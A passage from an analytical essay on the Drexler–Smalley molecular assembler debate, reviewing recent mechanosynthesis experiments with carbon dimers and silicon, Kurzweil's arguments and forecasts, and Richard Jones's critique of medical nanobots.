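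The steps in between are known from calculation. The outer carbon atom bonds to one of the two silicon atoms. As the probe retracts, the bond between germanium and carbon breaks, and the dimer briefly stands upright on the silicon with a loose end. It then leans over the trough and bonds to the second silicon atom. The bond angles of the first silicon atom and the nearby germanium tilt the dimer in the right direction without a manipulator's guidance, and the hydrogen caps leave it no other convenient place to attach. As Drexler had said they would, existing bonds here do most of what Smalley thought required extra fingers.

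### The yields

Cowie and colleagues repeated the procedure to build a pattern of eight carbon atoms in four steps. They placed two dimers side by side, then added another on top of each, forming two four-carbon chains lying across the trough.

| Step | Successes | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place a dimer | 184 of 197 | 93% | 89–96% |
| Place a second beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% | 91–99% |
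| Extend one to four carbons | 45 of 49 | 92% | 81–97% |
| Extend the other to four carbons | 27 of 32 | 84% | 68–93% |

The four rates multiply to about 70%, which should be the chance of completing the whole pattern without repairs. That figure is slightly too high, because each count begins with a site and a tool that are ready for use. The group also placed nine dimers in the shape of an X. At 93% each, all nine placements would succeed slightly more than half the time.

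Building a useful machine would take far more steps than this. If each step works 93% of the time and nobody corrects the failures, the chance of completing 1,000 steps is about 3 in 10³². For an even chance, each step would have to work about 99.93% of the time. An operator who checks each step can stop when one fails and perhaps fix it. But a misplaced carbon dimer is harder to correct than a dangling bond that has hopped sideways, because the dimer may bond to the silicon as firmly as it did to the tool.

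Of the 351 attempts, 24 failed, and in nine of those the tool took a hydrogen atom from beside the site instead of delivering its carbon. The last step had the lowest success rate and the only wrong carbon product that appeared repeatedly. Cowie and colleagues suspect that either the tool or the new chain bonded to the neighboring finished chain. The lower success rate could partly be chance, since this step was attempted only 32 times. Still, such bonding is the kind of problem Smalley had in mind when he wrote about neighboring atoms, and it would probably become more common as structures become denser.

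### Sticking

The carbon transfers are more surprising than the hydrogen ones because of the bond strengths. Under the rule used in the earlier calculations, a tool should release its load when the load bonds more strongly to the workpiece. But Cowie and colleagues calculated a strength of 119.9 kcal/mol for the tool's germanium-carbon bond and 118.5 kcal/mol for the workpiece's silicon-carbon bond. The tool released the load in the great majority of attempts even though its bond was slightly stronger.

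The computed bond strengths were probably misleading because they come from small stand-in molecules and leave out much of what happens. A difference of 1.4 kcal/mol is within the error of the method. Real bonds under tension also break at different angles and in a particular order, and the dimer ends up with two bonds to silicon instead of one to germanium, so the whole transfer is downhill in energy. Cowie and colleagues state that the experiment, rather than the calculation, shows which bond breaks first. This is a bit worrying for anyone planning a long list of reactions from computed bond strengths, even though the error favored the designers this time.

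*Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same tool did stick on bare silicon, without the hydrogen. The tool left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts (54%), and in many of the others it kept the carbon and also pulled a silicon atom out of the crystal. Smalley's "often" fairly describes that result. Once the group had prepared the site with hydrogen and two dangling bonds, the tool left its carbon behind in 93% of attempts, and at most one of the 351 attempts removed a silicon atom.

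Blue and colleagues then redesigned the molecule to remove silicon on purpose. They replaced its germanium atom with carbon, which bound the dimer more strongly by about 6 kcal/mol, and shortened the legs so that the molecule had fewer ways to attach to the wafer. The new version removed silicon in all 63 trials at 4 K and all 100 at 77 K, and it never left its carbon behind. The group used it to remove about ten atoms from the surface, one after another, in the shape of an L.

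Success in all 163 trials does not rule out a failure rate of up to about 2%, which would be far too high for 1,000 uncorrected steps. In some trials, a second silicon atom came loose and stayed on the surface, and the operator had to pick it up with another tool. Blue and colleagues call this "a preliminary form of error correction".

### How Smalley's claims fare

Smalley had predicted that pushing two molecules together would usually cause the wrong reaction. In the carbon experiments, the intended reaction occurred 327 times out of 351. One tool was enough each time, and it worked in a vacuum, without the enzyme-like molecule or the liquid that Smalley had thought necessary.

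A defender of Smalley could reply that the prepared site is a little like an enzyme, since the atoms around it steer the dimer into place. The poor results on bare silicon lend this some support. But Smalley treated enzymes as the alternative to a mechanical arm. Here the arm moved up and down while a rigid crystal and a molecule of a few dozen atoms steered the dimer, and neither the crystal nor the molecule needed water to hold its shape.

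Smalley's remark about "a very, very short list" of reactions has held up better. The list now includes removing hydrogen from silicon, attaching a carbon dimer to silicon, attaching one dimer to another and removing silicon. These four reactions were all carried out on one face of one crystal, whereas Freitas and Merkle had computed 65 sequences for diamond and related materials. *Mechanosynthesis*, a sympathetic commentary on the CBN papers, argues that the dispute was always about whether reliable mechanical control of reactions is possible, and that the new experiments begin to answer it. They are only a beginning, because Smalley was also talking about a machine that could make almost anything.

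### Distance from an assembler

The largest carbon structure built in these experiments by joining carbon to carbon is a chain of four atoms. A chain lacks the cross-linking that makes diamond stiff, and none of the work so far has involved diamond. Every tool approached an open, nearly flat surface, where a slim molecule has plenty of room. Nobody has yet had to reach into a corner or build several layers up, which are the tasks where the fat fingers objection would be hardest to answer.

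The CBN groups also identify their products mainly from images, which they compare with simulated ones, using changes in the tool as a further clue. Lee and Ho, by contrast, measured the vibrations of their molecules. The evidence for the single dimer on silicon is good, because the same feature appears when researchers make it by another route, from acetylene. The four-carbon chain has no such precedent, and its simulated image contains a dark line that the real one does not show, which Cowie and colleagues attribute to limited resolution. The company owns the underlying data for the silicon work and considers requests from academics. All the authors work or have worked there.

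Each tool is a molecule on the wafer that delivers its carbon once and is then spent, so the operator moves on to another. The nine-tool proposal relied on recharging its tools, but this procedure does not recharge them. Some molecules break during use, and Barrera and colleagues do not know what happens to them when they break. It is also unclear why only some of the molecules on a wafer give good images of a hydrogen-covered probe.

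These reactions take place one at a time, in ultra-high vacuum and mostly within about four degrees of absolute zero. The finished carbon structures stayed intact for days, and the simple dimers for up to weeks, but they were kept at that same temperature. The silicon removal at 77 K is the only result so far from warmer conditions. It is encouraging because liquid nitrogen, which can cool to that temperature, is much cheaper and easier to use than liquid helium. At room temperature, heat would allow many reactions that the cold prevents. In every reaction so far, the probe moved straight in and straight back out. Barrera and colleagues suggest that moving it sideways as well could steer harder reactions toward the wanted product.

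## Kurzweil's case from biology and technological trends

Kurzweil did no chemistry of his own and relied mostly on the chemistry of Drexler, Merkle and their colleagues. But he also argued from the history of technology that assemblers were coming, and predicted roughly when they would arrive.

### One probe and a living cell

In his 2003 essay, Kurzweil first accused Smalley of attacking a straw man. He wrote that Smalley's assembler has five to ten fingers to hold and place each atom, while Drexler's proposal and most later ones have a single probe with a reactive tip. Kurzweil's description fits most of the designs, but not Merkle's reactions with several tools.

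His evidence that such tips would work is weaker than it sounds. He wrote that research had "extensively confirmed" the feasibility of moving hydrogen atoms with Drexler's version of the abstraction tool, but his example, the 1991 paper by Musgrave, Merkle and colleagues, reports a calculation. He also pointed to the growth of artificial diamond from a gas. Carbon fragments do bond to a diamond surface in that process, but they land at random, whereas a tool would have to place them at specific spots.

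Kurzweil called life "the ultimate existence proof" of a molecular assembler. Merkle and Freitas had already cited the ribosome as such a proof, and Kurzweil extended the argument to the whole cell. He listed the parts an assembler needs and found a counterpart for each in the cell. The ribosome serves as both the computer and the construction robot, and DNA stores the instructions. Short RNA molecules and peptides block the instructions that a particular cell doesn't need, and the cell's outer boundary protects the chemistry inside. Kurzweil wrote that life would be impossible if Smalley were right.

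By then Smalley had agreed that enzymes and ribosomes do precise chemistry, so this last point did not answer his objection. The comparison with a cell better answers his practical questions about how a tiny machine could find the right part or run a long program, because cells do both. But Kurzweil wanted machines that outdo cells. He wrote that protein has "profound limitations in strength and speed" and that diamondoid nanobots could be thousands of times faster and stronger. In his 2005 book he added that biology can use only chemicals that fold from a one-dimensional string of amino acids. Smalley had made much the same complaint about biology, and the existence of cells does not show that a machine could escape these limits.

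### Enzymes without water

Kurzweil's best point is against Smalley's mistaken claim that enzymes need water. He replied that many enzymes also work in water-free organic solvents, and that some act on vapors with no liquid present. He cited a 1984 paper in *Science* by Zaks and Klibanov, who had tested a fat-splitting enzyme from pig pancreas in a liquid that was 99% organic. When they dried the enzyme further, it withstood 100 °C for hours and remained active. Klibanov, a professor at MIT, wrote in 2003 that Smalley's statements on the subject were incorrect and that "hundreds and perhaps thousands" of papers had followed his first.

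Enzymes' ability to work without water matters less for assemblers than Kurzweil suggested. Living cells had made and folded these enzymes in water before anyone dried them, and a dried enzyme still can't make a silicon crystal or a piece of steel. Smalley's question about which dry chemistry would build a radio therefore remained open.

Kurzweil also misreported Smalley and Drexler. He wrote that, according to Smalley, only biological enzymes could carry out enzyme-like reactions, but Smalley had asked for something like an enzyme and had insisted only that known enzymes need water. Kurzweil also credited Drexler with having already corrected Smalley about water, but Drexler never mentions enzymes working outside water in the letters in Baum's *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (2003).

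### "We don't have it today"

Kurzweil thought Smalley's argument amounted to saying that molecular assemblers must be impossible because we don't have them today. He had seen critics of artificial intelligence make the same mistake when they assumed the limits of current programs were permanent. Kurzweil wrote that the chess champion Garry Kasparov scoffed in 1990 at the idea that a machine could beat him, then lost to one in 1997. Early skeptics of heavier-than-air flight could likewise ask why nobody had demonstrated it.

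Kurzweil's criticism is mostly unfair to Smalley, who had argued from crowding, sticking and the many ways a reaction can go wrong, which would be reasons for doubt at any date. The criticism does fit one sentence in Smalley's last letter, where he took Drexler's "failure to provide a working strategy" as a sign that Drexler implicitly agreed the idea could not work. Kurzweil's examples are also flawed because he chose them from the skeptics who turned out to be wrong and left out those who turned out to be right, such as skeptics of perpetual motion machines.

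Kurzweil ended by warning that denying both the promise and the danger of molecular assembly would backfire and leave research without guidance. Drexler had said something similar in his open letter. Kurzweil added a comparison with the internet, which brought software viruses but also defenses against them. He argued that few people would give up the internet to get rid of the viruses.

Kurzweil took most of the technical content from others, as his notes make clear. The single probe came from Drexler, the tip reactions from Merkle and his co-authors, and the reply about thermal motion from Merkle's essay *"That's Impossible!"* Kurzweil added the comparison with a whole cell, the reference to Zaks and Klibanov, the parallel with artificial intelligence and a forecast based on trends.

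### The version in the book

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil kept the essay's order and many of its sentences, but he made some claims more cautious and others less so. In 2003 he wrote that Drexler had given "existence proofs" for each main part of an assembler, and in 2005 he called them "feasibility arguments", which is more accurate. But where he had written in the essay that later work had strengthened every aspect of Drexler's designs, he wrote "validated" in the book.

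Kurzweil also cited newer experiments. One, at Osaka University, was apparently the work by Oyabu and colleagues on moving silicon atoms by mechanical force alone. In another, a group in Munich built a "hand" out of DNA that could select one of several proteins, bind to it and release it on command. The hand is a real example of a molecular device releasing what it holds, but a protein is a huge molecule, and the hand holds it by much weaker forces than the bonds Smalley had in mind in his "sticky fingers" objection.

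Kurzweil made his largest claim about a study that General Dynamics carried out for NASA. The researchers simulated robots built from molecular modules and found that they could reproduce themselves. Kurzweil wrote that this demonstrated the feasibility of self-replicating nanoscale machines. The simulation supports the logic of copying, but someone would still have to find the reactions that make the modules.

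### Nineteen million years

Smalley's 2001 article in Scientific American also raised the question of how much one assembler could make. Chemists count atoms in moles, and a mole is about 6 × 10²³ atoms, which for carbon weighs 12 grams. Suppose one assembler places a billion atoms per second:

6 × 10²³ atoms ÷ 10⁹ atoms per second = 6 × 10¹⁴ seconds, or about 19 million years.

A trillion assemblers working together would need only ten minutes.

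A billion atoms per second is also generous. In 2003, Drexler spoke of megahertz frequencies, or about a million steps per second. If each step places one atom, a single assembler would need 19 billion years to make the same 12 grams, which is longer than the age of the universe. A trillion assemblers would need a week. Kurzweil's book mentions estimates as high as 10¹⁸ robots, which would need less than a second.

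Kurzweil agreed with Smalley that a single nanobot would be useless, and answered that nanobots would have to replicate themselves to reach the trillions needed. Smalley had already made this point in his article, where he explained that the idea depends on self-replication because a single assembler would work too slowly.

An assembler of a billion atoms, placing a million per second, could copy itself in about 17 minutes. Forty doublings would turn one assembler into a trillion in about 11 hours. After 60 doublings, in less than 17 hours, the assemblers would weigh about 20 kilograms. After 80, still within the first day, they would weigh more than 20,000 tonnes if they had enough energy and raw material. This is the gray goo danger that Smalley had tried to dismiss, and Kurzweil accepted it as a risk that came with solving the production problem.

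### Broadcast instructions

Kurzweil took his proposed safeguard from Drexler and Merkle. A central computer stores the program and sends the same instruction to all the assemblers at once. Each assembler has a small memory that records what it is building, so it can ignore some instructions and fill in details for others, but none holds the whole program. If replication gets out of control, an operator stops it by ending the broadcast. Kurzweil considered this safer than biology, in which every cell carries the complete code.

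As long as everyone uses it, the broadcast design removes the autonomy that makes the replicators in Freitas's *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* dangerous. Kurzweil's essay did not discuss deliberate evasion, but in the book he conceded that "a determined and knowledgeable adversary" could get around the safeguard. Such a person could presumably build a replicator that carries its whole program, as a bacterium does. Kurzweil also mentioned other protections, such as making assemblers depend on a special raw material, and noted Drexler's point that an assembler does not have to copy itself.

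### The forecasts

Kurzweil wrote in both the essay and the book that molecular assembly would provide tools against poverty, pollution and disease "by the 2020s". In the essay, he based this date mainly on the trend toward smaller technology. He calculated that the smallest features of machines and electronics were shrinking by a factor of about 4 per decade in each dimension, and that most electronics and many mechanical devices would have features below 100 nanometers by the 2020s. Eight months earlier, in *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), he had given the factor as 5.6.

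Even if the trend held, it would not lead to an assembler by then. When Kurzweil wrote, the features in electronics had just shrunk below 100 nanometers, which is about 650 times the length of the bond between two carbon atoms in diamond. Shrinking them by that factor would take about 47 years at the slower rate and 38 at the faster one, which gives a date between 2041 and 2050.

The deeper problem is that a size trend describes what engineers achieve by switching from one method to another. They can keep making smaller transistors without positioning a reactive molecule. The energy barriers of the reaction determine whether a tool places its carbon or pulls an atom out of the surface. Faster computers can help a chemist calculate those barriers and better instruments can help test them, but neither can lower a barrier that is too high. A trend may be a reason to expect more attempts, but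 it can't show that any of them will succeed.

Freitas and Merkle instead based their estimate on the history of replicating machines. In 1957 Penrose demonstrated simple blocks that could replicate with manual help, and 45 years later, in 2002, Suthakorn, Cushing and Chirikjian built a Lego robot that replicated automatically. At the microscopic scale, Jeon and colleagues assembled a living amoeba by hand in 1970 from three parts taken from other amoebas, and Morowitz did it with five parts in 1974. Freitas and Merkle added 45 years to those dates and estimated that the first molecular assembler or nanofactory would be built between 2015 and 2019.

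They said only that the history "might suggest" this, and thought the schedule depended more on money than on technical difficulty. The forecast is still weak because it rests on a single interval, and nothing about Lego robots implies that the same interval should apply to chemistry. Also, when researchers put together pieces of an amoeba, the amoeba still does nearly all the molecular work.

Both of the dates in that range have passed without an assembler. According to *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast*, Drexler predicted in 1986 that assemblers would arrive within 30 years, and that earlier deadline has also passed. Kurzweil's "by the 2020s" has three years left if it means the end of the decade. But as of late 2026, the best laboratory work on joining carbon to carbon has produced four-atom chains close to absolute zero, which is a long way from tools against poverty and disease.

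Twenty years after Kurzweil's book, Richard Jones, the physicist Freitas and Merkle answered in 2008, reviewed the field's progress in Soft Machines' *The slow road to digital matter*. He says Kurzweil expected "full molecular nanotechnology" around 2025, and he contrasts its slow progress with the huge progress in artificial intelligence. Some of Drexler's supporters blame a hostile scientific establishment for the slow progress. Jones doubts this because the quarrel was largely American and did not bind researchers elsewhere, and because proving a Nobel laureate wrong is good for a career. He thinks the early proponents underestimated the practical difficulties and drew the wrong lessons from biology.

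Two of Kurzweil's own examples support Jones on this point. Kurzweil had cited Ben Feringa's molecular motor and Nadrian Seeman's walking DNA robot as steps toward Drexler's machines, but both approaches owe more to the way biology works at the molecular scale than to mechanical engineering. Feringa shared a Nobel Prize in 2016, and Seeman's work founded a field in which researchers build structures to a digital design.

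Kurzweil still expects molecular machines but has changed his predicted date for them. In his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he predicts that individual atoms will be placed around the 2030s, according to Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024). Rich (2024), in *Robots in your veins*, describes a future that still depends on microscopic robots in the bloodstream, and Honigmann reports that Kurzweil still lists gray goo among the dangers.

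### Robots in the bloodstream

Jones had also checked some of Kurzweil's sources. In *Nanobots, nanomedicine, Kurzweil, Freitas and Merkle* (Soft Machines, 2009), he examined a prediction that nanobots would provide fully convincing virtual reality by 2030. Kurzweil had supported it with "neuron transistors" that exchange signals with nerve cells, supposedly without touching them. In the paper he cited, the cells grow directly on the transistors, in flat cultures rather than in a brain. Kurzweil had also written that quantum dots, tiny semiconductor particles, could let neurons and electronics communicate. The researchers he cited had attached the dots to neurons and suggested future devices might control the cells.

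These two references are a small sample, and they come from outside the chapter's argument with Smalley. But Kurzweil does the same thing in that argument, where he counts a calculation as confirmation and a simulation as a demonstration.

Jones mainly objected to the idea of rigid machines working inside the body. In a 2008 article, excerpted at length in Foresight Institute's *Which way(s) to advanced nanotechnology?*, he wrote that at the scale of a cell, water behaves like thick molasses and its molecules constantly bombard everything in it. Surfaces attract one another strongly and proteins stick to almost anything, so he asked what would keep a nanobot's gears from clogging. He thought such machines would have almost no economic importance if they worked only in a vacuum at low temperatures.

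Freitas and Merkle replied that the gears would sit inside sealed housings and that researchers had already engineered surfaces to control how proteins stick to them. They also considered it normal to make a robot under one set of conditions and use it under another, as manufacturers do with most products.

Jones granted the last point but thought the housing only moved the problem to its openings. A computer chip made in a clean room works in a dusty office because it is completely sealed and only electrical signals pass in and out. A medical nanobot would have to exchange molecules with the body, so its housing would need openings that admit the right molecules and keep out all the others. He had seen no convincing design for such a housing. He added that protein-resistant coatings work fairly well in the laboratory but much less well in the body, which soon clears even drug carriers that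 have them.

He thought the machines broke no law of physics, but that this did not make them likely. He did not claim to have proved them impossible.
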